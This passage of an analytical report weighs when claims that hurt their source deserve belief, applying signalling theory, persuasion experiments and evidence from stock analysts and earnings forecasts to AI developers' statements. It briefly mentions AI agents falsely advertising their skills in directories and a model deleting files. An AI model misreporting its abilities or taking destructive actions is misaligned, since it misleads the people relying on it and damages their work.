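A company's statement can therefore be credible even if an honest company loses almost nothing by making it. A money-back guarantee costs a shopkeeper little if his kettles work and a lot if they break. Similarly, a developer that reported its scores accurately loses little by letting outsiders rerun its tests. A reader who believed only statements that hurt their source would miss this good evidence.

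### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a message that is equally easy to send whether it is true or false, and that nobody can check. It can still carry some information when the source and its audience want similar things. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a source in this position does best to be vague, reporting only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The ranges tend to get wider as their interests diverge.

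Suppose a developer knows what share of a customer's office tasks its model can do. The customer thinks every figure from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and wants to rely on the model exactly as much as its ability warrants. The developer wants the customer to rely on it 10 percentage points more. If the customer took exact figures at face value, the developer would add 10 points to each one, and the customer would stop believing them.

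But the developer can credibly say whether the figure is above or below 30%. The customer responds to "below 30%" by assuming 15%, and to "above 30%" by assuming 65%, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the true figure is 20%, the developer would like the customer to assume 30%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so it truthfully gives the lower range. At exactly 30% it would like the customer to assume 40%, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference. Above that it prefers the higher range. The number of ranges it can use depends on how far it wants to push the customer:

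| Extra reliance the developer wants | Most ranges it can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1 (the customer learns nothing) |

In this example the unfavorable message is also the more precise one, because "below 30%" covers 30 points and "above 30%" covers 70. The developer is tempted to exaggerate, so customers can trust its favorable message only if that message is broad.

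Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later found incorrect statements in the proof that such ranges exist, but repaired the proof and confirmed the theorem. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a source can reveal everything when both sides want the same outcome, but nothing useful when one side's gain is the other's loss. A developer that wants people to rely on its model as much as possible, whatever the model can do, also has no credible message unless lying carries some risk, for example because customers will eventually discover the lie.

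AI systems that hire one another have the same problem. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, considers public directories where AI agents list their skills for other agents to use. An agent that summarizes contracts badly can publish the same listing as one that does it well. Agents looking for help can't tell them apart, so the good one earns nothing for its extra effort. Mittal proposes giving agents test questions with known answers, publishing test results that anyone can reproduce, and keeping a record of past performance. Honest listing becomes the best policy when a provider would lose more in total by keeping up a false claim than it would gain by making it. The argument is theoretical, with no new measurements, and Mittal concedes that a provider could still profit for a while by colluding with whoever tests it.

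### When an enthusiast says no

In 1985 Randall Calvert, a political scientist, argued that a rational decision maker can sometimes do better with a biased adviser than with a neutral one. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. If an adviser who would usually favor a proposal opposes it, the leader learns of a danger that a neutral adviser's opposition might not have revealed.

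Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system for reading X-rays and thinks it 80% likely to work. The hospital will gain $1 million if it buys a system that works and lose $1 million if it buys one that doesn't, so it should buy whenever it thinks success more likely than failure. It can consult one of two advisers:

| | Warns if the system fails | Warns if the system works | Chance it works after a warning |
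|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral adviser | 75% | 25% | 57% |
| Enthusiast | 40% | 2% | 17% |

Even after a warning from the neutral adviser, the system is more likely to succeed than fail, so the hospital would buy it anyway and the advice is worthless. A warning from the enthusiast would persuade the hospital not to buy. In 1,000 such decisions, the enthusiast would warn against 80 of the 200 bad systems and 16 of the 800 good ones. These warnings would save the hospital a net $64 million, even though the enthusiast would fail to warn about most of the bad systems.

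The result depends on how likely the hospital thought success was before it heard any advice. If it had thought success and failure equally likely, it would have earned $250 million over 1,000 decisions by following the neutral adviser and $190 million by following the enthusiast. The saving also depends on how often the enthusiast gives warnings. If both of the enthusiast's warning rates were a tenth as high, each warning would be just as strong as evidence, but the saving in the original example would fall from $64 million to $6.4 million.

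Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built on Calvert's work by letting the adviser choose words strategically. Suppose a project's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. A neutral adviser recommends it when the value is above 0, so a recommendation implies an average value of 5. An adviser who dislikes the project by 4 units recommends it only when its value is above 4, which implies an average of 7. An enthusiast who favours it by 4 units recommends it when its value is above −4, which implies an average of 3. The reluctant adviser's approval is therefore stronger evidence that the project is good, but it comes only 30% of the time, compared with 70% for the enthusiast's.

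A policy maker who only wants to make the right decision should choose an adviser who shares her leaning, because that adviser will support a proposal exactly when she would want to adopt it. But if she also has to convince a skeptical parliament, Letterie and Swank found that she may do better with a more skeptical adviser. Evans and Reiche (2022), in *When is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, compare advisers biased for and against what the decision maker already plans to do. When evidence is verifiable, they favor the contrarian, who has less reason to hide facts that count against the plan. When detailed information is easy to obtain, however, the better choice depends on how likely each outcome was to begin with. The best adviser is therefore not necessarily the one whose statements most deserve belief.

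### When silence is bad news

Many developers publish scores that outsiders can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which a source can withhold information but cannot lie. In the simplest version, the source reveals everything.

Imagine five developers whose models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a test. Customers know these are the scores, but not which developer has which. If nobody published, customers would assume each model scored the average, 70, so the developers with 80 and 90 would publish. Customers would then assume the remaining three scored their average, 60, so the developer with 70 would publish. That would leave an average of 55, so the developer with 60 would publish too, and customers would conclude that the last developer scored 50.

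Under these conditions, publishing a mediocre score is not a statement against interest. The developer with 60 does better by publishing than by staying silent, because customers would have taken silence to mean a lower score. Its score is believable because people can check it, and the developer deserves no special credit for candor.

This reasoning fails if publishing is expensive. If it cost each developer the equivalent of 7 points, the developer with a score of 60 would gain only 5 points by publishing, so it would stay silent, as would the one with 50. The reasoning also fails if customers don't know who has taken the test. Suppose there are five more developers, equally good on average, that never ran it. If the developers with 50 and 60 also stayed silent, customers would estimate the average score of the whole silent group at about 66, so both would do better by not publishing. The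 reasoning may also fail because customers don't notice that a score is missing, or disagree about whether a high score is good news.

Outside testing doesn't always encourage developers to disclose more. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* considers several sources that hold evidence about the same question. It concludes that, under some conditions, when disclosure is costly, each source reveals less if it expects the others to reveal more, and the audience can end up worse informed. If hiding or falsifying evidence is costly instead, greater openness by one source encourages the others to reveal more.

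### Losing now to be believed later

Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. AI developers make claims often, so they may accept a small loss now to be believed about something more important later. In Joel Sobel's 1985 model, an unfriendly source can behave like a friendly one for a while, earning trust by telling the truth about minor matters, and then exploit that trust when the stakes are high.

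Suppose half of all developers are honest and half are opportunists, and each has found a small fault in its model. Admitting the fault costs $1 million, and the honest developers always admit it. Next year each opportunist will claim that its model can run a factory unsupervised, whether or not it can, and will make $20 million if customers believe it. Customers will believe the claim only if they are at least two-thirds sure the developer is honest.

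If no opportunist admitted the small fault, customers would be certain that any developer admitting it was honest, so every opportunist would want to admit it too. If they all did, customers would be only 50% sure that a developer admitting the fault was honest, and the developer would gain nothing by admitting it. If half of the opportunists admit the fault, a third of the developers admitting it are opportunists, so the admission raises customers' confidence that a developer is honest from 50% to two-thirds.

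All of these small admissions are true, but readers may wrongly treat them as evidence for the later claim about factories. Friedman's argument that a damaging remark can make the statements around it more credible is therefore weak when the source stands to gain much more from those statements than it lost by the remark. A developer that wanted only to look candid could also invent a trivial fault, such as excessive politeness, and then even the admission itself would be weak evidence.

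Reputation can also distort what honest people say. In a 2001 model by Stephen Morris, an honest adviser worries about looking like a biased one. If biased advisers usually praise AI systems, an honest adviser who thinks a system works well may hesitate to say so, or may even criticize it, so that people will listen to them next time. Such criticism appears to go against an interest in selling AI, but it helps the adviser seem independent. Criticism then becomes less informative because some of it comes from people who don't believe it.

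### Two audiences at once

As the earlier example of Google's October finding showed, a second audience can weaken a statement against interest. In 1989 Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed that a second audience can also make a source more credible, an effect they called mutual discipline.

Suppose a developer says that its model can do the work of a software engineer. Investors who believe this will reward the developer, but they will withdraw some of their support if the model turns out to be incapable. Regulators who believe it will impose expensive rules. In millions of dollars, the developer's payoffs from being believed, compared with those from denying the ability, might be:

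| Who hears the claim | Model has the ability | Model lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Investors only | +10 | +4 |
| Regulators only | −6 | −6 |
| Both | +4 | −2 |

The developer would claim the ability in a private meeting with investors and deny it in a private meeting with regulators, whether or not the model has it, so neither group would learn anything. But if the developer has to make one public statement to both groups, it will claim the ability only when the model has it.

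A statement can also be less credible in public than in private. Suppose a developer could warn a regulator that its model might help criminals break into computers. If the warning is true, the developer gains $2 million from the regulator's help in fixing the problem. If it is false, the developer loses $1 million to a pointless inspection. A private warning is therefore credible, because the developer gains only if it is true. Now suppose that investors also hear the warning, take it as a sign of a powerful model, and add $5 million to the company's value whether or not the warning is true. The developer would then gain $7 million from a true warning and $4 million from a false one, so it would issue the warning either way.

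A confidential report to a regulator might therefore deserve more weight than a press release with the same warning, unless the developer expected the report to leak.

### The limit set by honest error

Most of the models above assume that the source knows the truth. A real developer has only test results and its employees' opinions, which can be wrong. Suppose it believes that its model has a certain fault with probability 0.9 if the fault is real and 0.1 if it isn't. Let s be the probability that it reports a fault it believes in, and d the probability that it reports a fault it doesn't believe in. Then

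likelihood ratio = (0.9s + 0.1d) / (0.1s + 0.9d)

If the developer never reports a fault it doesn't believe in, d is zero, s cancels out, and the ratio is 9. If s is 0.3 and d is 0.03, the ratio is only about 4.8. Making the admission more damaging to the developer might reduce d to 0.003, which would raise the ratio to about 8.3. But no sacrifice can raise it above 9, because a developer that is sincerely mistaken will make the same sacrifice as one that is right. For someone who initially thought the fault 30% likely, the admission can raise that to at most 79%.

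Fear of the loss might make the developer run a second, independent test with the same error rates and report the fault only if both tests found it. The limit would then rise to 0.81 / 0.01, or 81. A second test would add much less if it used the same faulty software as the first.

The limit for a favorable claim may be lower, even if nobody lies. People who have spent a year building a model probably want to believe that it works. Suppose they come to believe in a new ability with probability 0.95 if the model has it and 0.4 if it doesn't. Their sincere boast then has a ratio of only about 2.4. Suppose they come to believe in a fault with probability 0.6 if it is real and 0.05 if it isn't. Their sincere admission then has a ratio of 12. The admission's extra weight of about 5 comes entirely from wishful thinking. If the staff judged good and bad news equally accurately and always reported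 their beliefs honestly, the extra weight would be 1.

### When a damaging claim deserves extra weight

In theory, a damaging claim deserves extra weight if the source had much less reason to make it if it was false than if it was true, and if the same was not true of a comparable boast. This requires that the source foresaw the loss and had no prospect of a larger reward, from another audience or in later dealings, that a false claim would have earned just as well.

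A company's potential loss makes an admission more credible only if the company could realistically have avoided that loss by staying silent. A company that expects a journalist to reveal a fault tomorrow loses little by admitting it today, and one whose customers already assume the worst may gain by admitting something milder. These admissions can still be reliable for another reason, which is that the journalist or the customers may be able to check them.

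The source must also be in a position to know. An engineer who has watched a model delete files is better placed to report the fault than an executive who has heard about it, even if the executive has more to lose by mentioning it.

The advantage of admissions over boasts as evidence is largest when the boasts are vague and uncheckable, and it shrinks when outsiders can verify good news as easily as bad. If a developer's boasts have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and honest error limits the ratio for its admissions to 9, an admission's ratio can be at most 6 times a boast's. It reaches that limit only if the developer never admits to a fault it doesn't believe exists.

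## Experiments on whom people believe

Signalling theory describes when a rational listener should give extra weight to a claim that damages the speaker. Psychologists have been testing since the 1960s whether ordinary listeners give it that weight. They usually present people with the same message from speakers with different interests and measure how much opinions change.

In the best-known early experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) had people read an argument about the powers of the courts, attributed to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker law enforcement, which would have suited him. When he argued for stronger law enforcement, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, lists eight other studies with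 broadly similar results, and two in which the predicted effect did not fully appear.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) studied how listeners decide that a speaker is biased. Their participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could clean up at once and risk financial trouble, or clean up gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favor of protecting the river. In some versions he had worked with environmental interests, and in others with industry. His audience was either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and businessmen who lived off tourism.

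The researchers distinguished two reasons to doubt the lawyer. If he has spent years among environmentalists, he may sincerely see only one side of the question, which is a knowledge bias. If he is addressing environmentalists, he may tell them what they want to hear, which is a reporting bias. Participants thought he was sincere but unreliable when his position matched his background, and insincere when it matched his audience's views. In both cases he was less persuasive than when he spoke against his background or his audience. In an AI company, an engineer who has spent a year building a model invites suspicion of a knowledge bias, while a press officer invites suspicion of a reporting bias.

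The effect on opinions may be modest. In Wood's follow-up, 288 female students read an interview in which a student named Jim disagreed with them about restricting pornography on campus. Some had already read that Jim was strongly for or against free speech, and others knew nothing about his views. Readers thought Jim less biased when his position on pornography clashed with his position on free speech, and he was somewhat more persuasive. But the overall effect on opinion fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and Jim did not do significantly better than when readers knew nothing about him. It is therefore unclear whether defying expectations makes a speaker more persuasive than one whose views are unknown, or only more persuasive than one who says what readers expect. Readers also remembered somewhat fewer of Jim's arguments when he surprised them, perhaps because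 they saw less need to check what he said.

### When Republicans contradict Republicans

Political scientists have tested the same idea on real disputes. *What Works* describes two experiments Berinsky ran in 2010 on the "death panel" rumor, which falsely claimed that President Obama's health care reform would allocate care to old and sick people according to their worth to society. Around 30% of Americans believed it. Some participants read only the rumor. Others also read a rebuttal from medical and retirement organizations, a Democratic politician or a Republican politician.

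The Republican's rebuttal worked best, among Democrats as well as Republicans. The organizations changed some minds, but their effect disappeared within a week. The Democrat did about as well as the organizations, but his rebuttal lowered support for the reform. It is less clear whether the Republican's effect lasted. Berinsky writes that people who had read the Republican's rebuttal were still more likely to reject the rumor a week later, but also that no overall shift in opinion persisted.

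Two other researchers later ran a similar test on climate change, with about 1,300 Americans recruited online. Everyone read a statement by Senator James Inhofe, a Republican, denying that people are warming the planet. Some then read a correction from a climatologist, a Democrat or a Republican. All three versions included the same sentence saying that over 90 percent of scientists agree that people are warming the planet. The Republican version did the most to persuade readers that scientists agree.

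Neither experiment isolates the effect of the speaker's interest, because a Republican reader may trust a Republican politician simply for being in the same party. In a pilot for the climate study, whose wording differed between speakers, a Republican correction was associated with a rise from 6.4 to 7.6 on a ten-point scale in Republican readers' belief that the climate is changing. Among Democrats the figure was 8.9 instead of 8.7, but they were already near the top of the scale. Party loyalty can't explain why Democrats also responded to the Republican in Berinsky's experiments.

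### Is it only surprise?

People may also have responded to these Republicans because their statements were unexpected. Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Through the Information Bubble*, tested the role of surprise four days before the 2024 presidential election. In one experiment, 268 Americans estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning, read that the polling analyst Nate Silver had a gut feeling that Trump would win, and then estimated the chance again. In the other, 260 people read that the forecaster Allan Lichtman had predicted a victory for Kamala Harris. Half of each group read that the report came from The New York Times, and half that it came from Fox News. Participants earned more money for more accurate estimates.

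The researchers calculated how far each person's odds moved, which gives the likelihood ratio that the person in effect assigned to the report. They published averages of its logarithm. If these are natural logarithms, the typical ratios in favor of what the report predicted were:

| Prediction | Reported by | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump wins | The New York Times | 1.10 | 1.19 |
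| Trump wins | Fox News | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Trump loses | The New York Times | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Trump loses | Fox News | 1.53 | 1.10 |

Beliefs changed most among Democrats who read on Fox News, a conservative channel, that Trump would lose. A ratio of 1.53 would have cut a 50% estimate of Trump's chances to about 40%. Bronnikov and colleagues conclude that surprise changed people's beliefs more than the source's credibility did.

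Their evidence for this is weak. The differences between the two outlets were not statistically significant, and the researchers inferred surprise from people's earlier beliefs instead of varying it separately. Republicans had good reason to be surprised when Fox News reported that Trump would lose, yet they hardly changed their estimates. People who began with a high estimate of Trump's chances did shift further toward Harris, as the surprise theory predicts. But some of that would happen anyway, because people whose first guess is too high by accident tend to guess lower the second time. Fox News also risked little by reporting somebody else's prediction, so this was at most a weak test of statements against interest.

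A smaller study separated surprise from interest more cleanly. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, noticed that in the earlier experiments, from Walster's onward, the speaker who surprised listeners had always spoken against his own interest as well. They gave 66 students the opening of a letter in which a student named Bill argued about who should get free tuition. In one version Bill was a finalist for a single scholarship, and recommended either himself or a rival. In the other, the scholarships would all go to one group. Bill, who was Black and whose parents had not attended the university, recommended either minority students or the children of alumni. Readers rated their surprise and Bill's trustworthiness from −3 to +3:

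| Whom Bill recommends | Surprise | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Himself | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| A rival | 2.13 | 1.86 |
| His own group | −1.26 | 1.36 |
| Another group | 1.56 | 0.87 |

Readers trusted Bill more, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, when he gave up his own chance of a scholarship. That is a large difference, although only half of the students took part in that comparison. When he argued against his group, surprise increased even more, but trust did not rise. Readers may have thought him disloyal as well as unselfish. A follow-up with 48 students, some of whom read about a White child of alumni who favored minority students, gave the same result.

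In a further experiment with 288 students, the surprise of a writer going against his group did lead readers to examine his arguments more closely. Earlier work by Priester and Petty had found the reverse for speakers who went against their own interest. Listeners trusted these speakers and examined their arguments less closely, especially listeners who did not much enjoy thinking hard.

Surprise alone therefore probably doesn't explain why people trust a speaker who gives something up. It could explain more of the political results, since a Republican who contradicts other Republicans goes against his group but may lose nothing himself. An AI researcher who risks her job or her shares by criticizing the industry resembles the Bill who recommended a rival. If she risks only her colleagues' disapproval, she is closer to the Bill who recommended another group.

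Listeners who treat a surprising admission as strong evidence can be badly mistaken. Suppose a developer would admit a certain fault with probability 0.02, whether or not its model had the fault. The admission would be very surprising, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, so it would provide no evidence that the model had the fault.

### Warning people about a chatbot

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) examined the opposite case, in which people learn that a source may be biased against them. Its 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without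 making up evidence.

Before the conversation, some people read a short warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party's views. Others read a longer warning that also described the politics of OpenAI's Sam Altman and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who had read no warning and by 0.86 among those who had read the longer one. The longer warning therefore reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). It also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. The shorter warning reduced persuasion by 23%, while a general notice that AI systems may be biased made no detectable difference.

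The warned participants stayed engaged, and those who had read the longer warning wrote more and argued back more. The chatbot still kept most of its influence over people who believed it was biased, so listeners may discount a suspect source less than they should.

Participants in this experiment may have discounted what the chatbot said for no good reason. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read that he had given $200,000 to help reelect President Biden. Both statements were true, so the same chatbot, with the same instructions, could seem hostile to either party. If the economists were right, the warnings also left people with more false beliefs.

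These experiments measure what persuades people and cannot show whom they should believe. When researchers attribute the same statement to a Democrat and a Republican, it is equally true in both cases, so any difference in belief comes from the listeners. Outside the laboratory, speakers choose what to claim, and their interests affect how often they make false claims. To learn whether claims that go against the speaker's interests are more accurate, researchers have to compare real claims with what later turned out to be true.

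### Confessing first

A source that knows people trust damaging statements can exploit that trust. Lawyers and public relations experts use the term "stealing thunder" for disclosing one's own bad news before others do. In a 1993 mock trial by Williams and colleagues, jurors found a defendant more credible, and were less likely to convict him, when his own side revealed damaging evidence before the prosecution could. In another mock trial, the tactic reduced guilty verdicts only among jurors who had little opportunity to think carefully about the case.

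How a source confesses also matters. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments about a politician or doctor named Brian. In the main one, 201 Canadian students read that Brian, an opponent of political corruption, had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some learned this from an oversight committee and others from Brian himself. In some versions, Brian added that he was speaking out to avoid breaking the public's trust, or that he and his team had found the donation through an extensive investigation.

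Across the six experiments, people found Brian more trustworthy and credible, but not more expert, when he added such explanations than when he only confessed. The explanations contained no substantial new facts about what he had done wrong. A developer could similarly earn trust by describing its careful testing and commitment to openness in a system card, while saying little about the fault it is admitting.

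Companies with poor reputations may gain the most from disclosing bad news themselves. In *Softening the blow* (2013), bad news did much less damage to these companies when they disclosed it than when a third party did. For companies with good reputations, it made no difference who disclosed it.

These results give a strategic developer a reason to confess small faults and hide serious ones. Suppose it would lose $2 million by admitting a small fault and $5 million if a journalist revealed it first. Admitting the fault is cheaper if the chance of exposure is above 40%. For a serious fault, the losses might be $80 million and $100 million, which raises the threshold to 80%. A developer that put the chance of exposure at 50% in both cases would admit the small fault and hide the serious one. The small admission might also win it trust, as in the reputation models, and make readers less likely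 to suspect the serious fault.

Disclosing bad news about oneself may be less persuasive to readers who recognize it as a tactic. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), an organization benefited from breaking its own bad news when participants were not explicitly aware that it was trying to persuade them.

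## Measured accuracy in financial markets and drug trials

Stock markets and drug trials are good places to measure how accurate claims by interested parties are. Analysts, companies and researchers make thousands of claims, it is usually possible to find out who pays them, and their claims can later be checked against a share price, an audited report or a regulator's file. Few claims about AI have all of these advantages.

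### Stock analysts

Stock analysts rate companies' shares "buy", "hold" or "sell". Many work for investment banks, which earn fees by helping the same companies issue shares. A bank may lose a client if its analyst rates the client's shares "sell", so that rating is a statement against interest, while a "buy" is self-serving. Independent research firms do no investment banking, so they have less reason to inflate ratings, although "buy" ratings tend to bring any brokerage more trading commissions.

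When the internet share boom ended in 2000, US regulators accused the banks of publishing optimistic research to win clients. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) reports that the banks agreed to pay $1.4 billion. Two of the best-known analysts, Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch and Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney, paid multimillion-dollar fines and received lifetime bans from the industry.

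*Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) covers ratings from January 1996 to June 2003. It compares abnormal returns, meaning a stock's returns beyond what general market movements would predict. Stocks that independent firms rated "buy" beat those that banks rated "buy" by 0.031 percentage points a day, or almost 8 points a year. For "hold" and "sell" ratings, where good advice means picking stocks that do badly, the banks did better by 0.018 points a day, or about 4.5 points a year.

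Skill alone can't explain both results, because analysts skilled enough to give better "sell" advice should also have given better "buy" advice. Fang and Yasuda (2005), in *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?*, found signs of both skill and bias. They compared analysts at nine leading banks with those at lesser firms between 1994 and 2003, and separated out the stars, whom fund managers elect each year in a magazine survey. Analysts at the leading banks gave better "sell" advice than analysts elsewhere, which suggests that they were more skilled. Yet after the boom, "buy" ratings from the leading banks' non-star analysts did particularly badly, while those from their stars remained valuable. The stars had issued far more downgrades. The others could probably see that their favorite stocks were in trouble, but were slow to admit it.

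The timing also suggests bias. The University of Michigan's *Buying stocks?* reports that after the NASDAQ index peaked in March 2000, independent firms' "buy" ratings beat the banks' by an average of 17 points a year. The gap was almost 22 points for companies that had recently issued shares, when a bank had most reason to please them. The gap also appeared at banks other than the ten that regulators punished. Barber warned in UC Davis' *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says* that the study covered a short period and that the difference might not persist after a change in regulation.

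A more direct test would look at ratings from the bank with the most to lose, usually the lead underwriter, which managed the company's share offering. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarizes a study that did this with ratings from 1994 to 2005. Stocks that lead underwriters rated "sell" did much worse than stocks they rated "buy" or "hold", while stocks that independent brokers rated "sell" did about as well as the ones they recommended. A "sell" rating was therefore much more informative from the banks most reluctant to give it than from brokers with little at stake.

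This can happen without anyone lying, as with the reluctant and enthusiastic advisers described earlier. Suppose a bank and an independent firm rank the same 100 stocks in the same order. The bank rates the top 60 "buy" and the bottom 5 "sell", while the independent firm rates the top 45 "buy" and the bottom 14 "sell". The independent firm's "buy" is better advice because those stocks rank 23rd on average, compared with about 30th for the bank's. The bank's "sell" is the stronger warning because those stocks rank 98th on average, compared with about 93rd for the independent firm's.

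These percentages are realistic. In 2002 a new US rule made firms publish how many ratings of each kind they gave, and in the second half of that year the share of "buy" ratings fell from 60% to 45% while "sell" ratings rose from 5% to 14%. The falling market probably caused some of the change. The University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* reports these figures, and its title states the main finding. A reader who doesn't know a source's interests can still learn a lot by counting how often it gives each verdict.

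Stock returns are an imperfect measure of accuracy because they also depend on which companies an analyst covers. *The Stock Selection and Performance of Buy-Side Analysts* (Groysberg, Healy and colleagues, 2012) studied analysts who advise their own investment firm and therefore have little reason to flatter companies. Their "buy" ratings did worse than those of brokers' analysts by 5.9% a year, but the difference came from the kinds of stocks they covered. Ignoring this would make it look as if brokers' conflicts of interest improved their analysts' advice.

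### Investors who ignore the conflict

Biased ratings do little harm to investors who know how to read them. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, studied trading on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts issued their ratings, using trade size to separate institutions, such as pension funds, from individuals. Only 4.5% of ratings were negative, so "hold" was usually bad news. Institutions sold after a "hold" and did no unusual buying after an ordinary "buy". Individuals took both ratings literally, buying after a "buy" and doing nothing after a "hold".

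Individuals also failed to distinguish between analysts whose bank had underwritten the company's shares and analysts whose bank had not, and they lost money as a result. Finding out who underwrote the shares can take some effort, but individuals didn't favor firms that never underwrite either, even though those are easy to identify.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar point out that some of the optimism may have been sincere. Analysts often choose which companies to cover and tend to pick ones they like. A bank may also finance a company because the bank overrates it. In either case the ratings would be too favorable even if every analyst reported an honest opinion, as with the hopeful engineers in the earlier model of honest error. An investor needs to discount the ratings whether or not the optimism is sincere, and doesn't have to know which is true.

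### Companies that forecast bad news

Companies often forecast their own earnings. A forecast below what outside analysts expect usually lowers the share price, so it looks like a statement against interest. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, examined 955 forecasts by 600 American firms between 1996 and 2000. They called a forecast good news if it was at or above the analysts' average and bad news if below, then compared each forecast with the earnings the company later reported.

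Good-news and bad-news forecasts were both too optimistic. The average error was 1.5% of the share price for good news and 1.8% for bad news, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a $50 share, those errors overstate earnings per share by 75 cents and 90 cents. When good news came from the sort of company whose forecasts tend to be inflated, investors discounted it and the share price rose less. They made no such allowance for bad news, and share prices corrected over the following weeks. Stocken suggested to Knowledge at Wharton that investors may reason that "since they have issued bad news, management probably has been truthful".

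Rogers and Stocken also found that companies may issue gloomy forecasts to deter competitors. When earnings were hard to predict, so that investors would struggle to detect a biased forecast, companies in industries with few competitors were more pessimistic than companies elsewhere. Companies in such industries usually earn high profits and would like to keep others out. Potential competitors can read the forecasts too, and discouraging them may be worth a temporary fall in the share price. Companies in financial trouble were more optimistic when earnings were hard to predict, perhaps because their managers wanted to keep their jobs.

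This motive was probably not what misled investors. When Rogers and Stocken divided the forecasts further, the later correction appeared only for bad-news forecasts that were likely to be too optimistic. Investors mistakenly assumed that the bad news was complete, when the truth was often worse. Rogers and Stocken were cautious about this result because relatively few forecasts were likely to be too pessimistic.

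Managers themselves describe a different motive, which is to publish a forecast they can beat. Call, Hribar and colleagues (2023) surveyed 357 managers for *Corporate Managers' Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance*. Only 13% of those whose companies publish forecasts worried about giving information to competitors. But 60% said they privately expected earnings above the midpoint of their published range, and fewer than 7% expected earnings below it. A manager who expects $1.05 a share might publish a range of 95 cents to $1.05, accept a slightly lower share price today, and get good headlines when the results come out. Such a forecast only looks like a statement against interest, because the company expects to gain from it within a few months.

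The forecasts in Rogers and Stocken's sample turned out too high, which seems at odds with managers aiming low. Differences between the two studies may partly explain this. They cover different decades, and the earlier one used forecasts made, on average, more than six months before the end of the year. Overconfidence may also contribute, because a manager who overestimates earnings can deliberately shade a forecast downward and still end up too high. Almost 90% of the surveyed managers were at least 70% confident that earnings would fall within their first published range, but their companies' earnings had done so only 31% of the time.

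### Understated or carefully checked?

*Litigation Risk and the Optimism in Long-horizon Management Forecasts of Bad News* (Hurwitz, 2012) found that bad-news forecasts were more optimistic than good-news ones, and attributed this to managers' fear of lawsuits. If a company reveals the full extent of its troubles, its share price may collapse and shareholders may sue at once. Revealing only part of them makes the company harder to sue, so managers admit that there is bad news but understate it. Hurwitz found this pattern only after Regulation FD, a US rule adopted in 2000, stopped companies from telling favored investors important news before everyone else.

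Unlike Rogers and Stocken, Hurwitz found that investors allowed for the bias correctly. Accounting Today's *Pessimistic forecasts leave bad taste* reports Hurwitz's explanation that share prices fall sharply after bad news because investors expect the truth to be worse than the forecast. For example, if a company lowers its forecast from $2.00 to $1.80 a share, investors might assume $1.70. The share price would then fall further than the company's own figure justified, and an observer could wrongly conclude that investors found the forecast especially credible.

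Cohen, Marcus and colleagues (2013), in *Walk Ups versus Walk Downs*, offer another explanation for the strong reaction. In 19,676 quarterly forecasts from 2001 to 2011, they found little bias in either good-news or bad-news forecasts. But good-news forecasts missed by more in both directions, with an average squared error roughly three times as large. Investors who understand this should pull a noisy forecast back toward the company's normal earnings. Cohen and colleagues estimate that investors should close about 10% of the gap between the two for bad-news forecasts, and up to a third for good-news forecasts. If a company normally earns $1.00 a share, a forecast of $1.30 might justify expecting only $1.20, while a forecast of 70 cents would justify expecting 73 cents.

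Their later version, *Waiting for guidance* (2018), reports that the difference in investors' reactions disappears after allowing for noise. It also reports that bad-news forecasts become more accurate as the results approach while good-news forecasts do not, which may explain the difference in noise. Cohen and colleagues conclude that managers take more trouble to verify bad news and hold it back while they do so. Investors therefore get more reliable bad news, but later. Under signalling theory, fear of a loss might lead a source to run a second test before admitting a fault, and this is evidence that some sources do. Good-news forecasts might also be noisier because the companies that issue them have less predictable businesses, in which case caution would explain less of the difference.

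These studies disagree partly because their dates and methods differ. Rogers and Stocken used the first annual forecast of each year, made well before the results, while Cohen and colleagues used quarterly forecasts. Managers have more room to bias a forecast when the results are far away. None of the studies found that bad-news forecasts were generally less biased than good-news ones, so a forecast that disappoints investors isn't enough to show that the company is being impartial.

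### Details that outsiders can check

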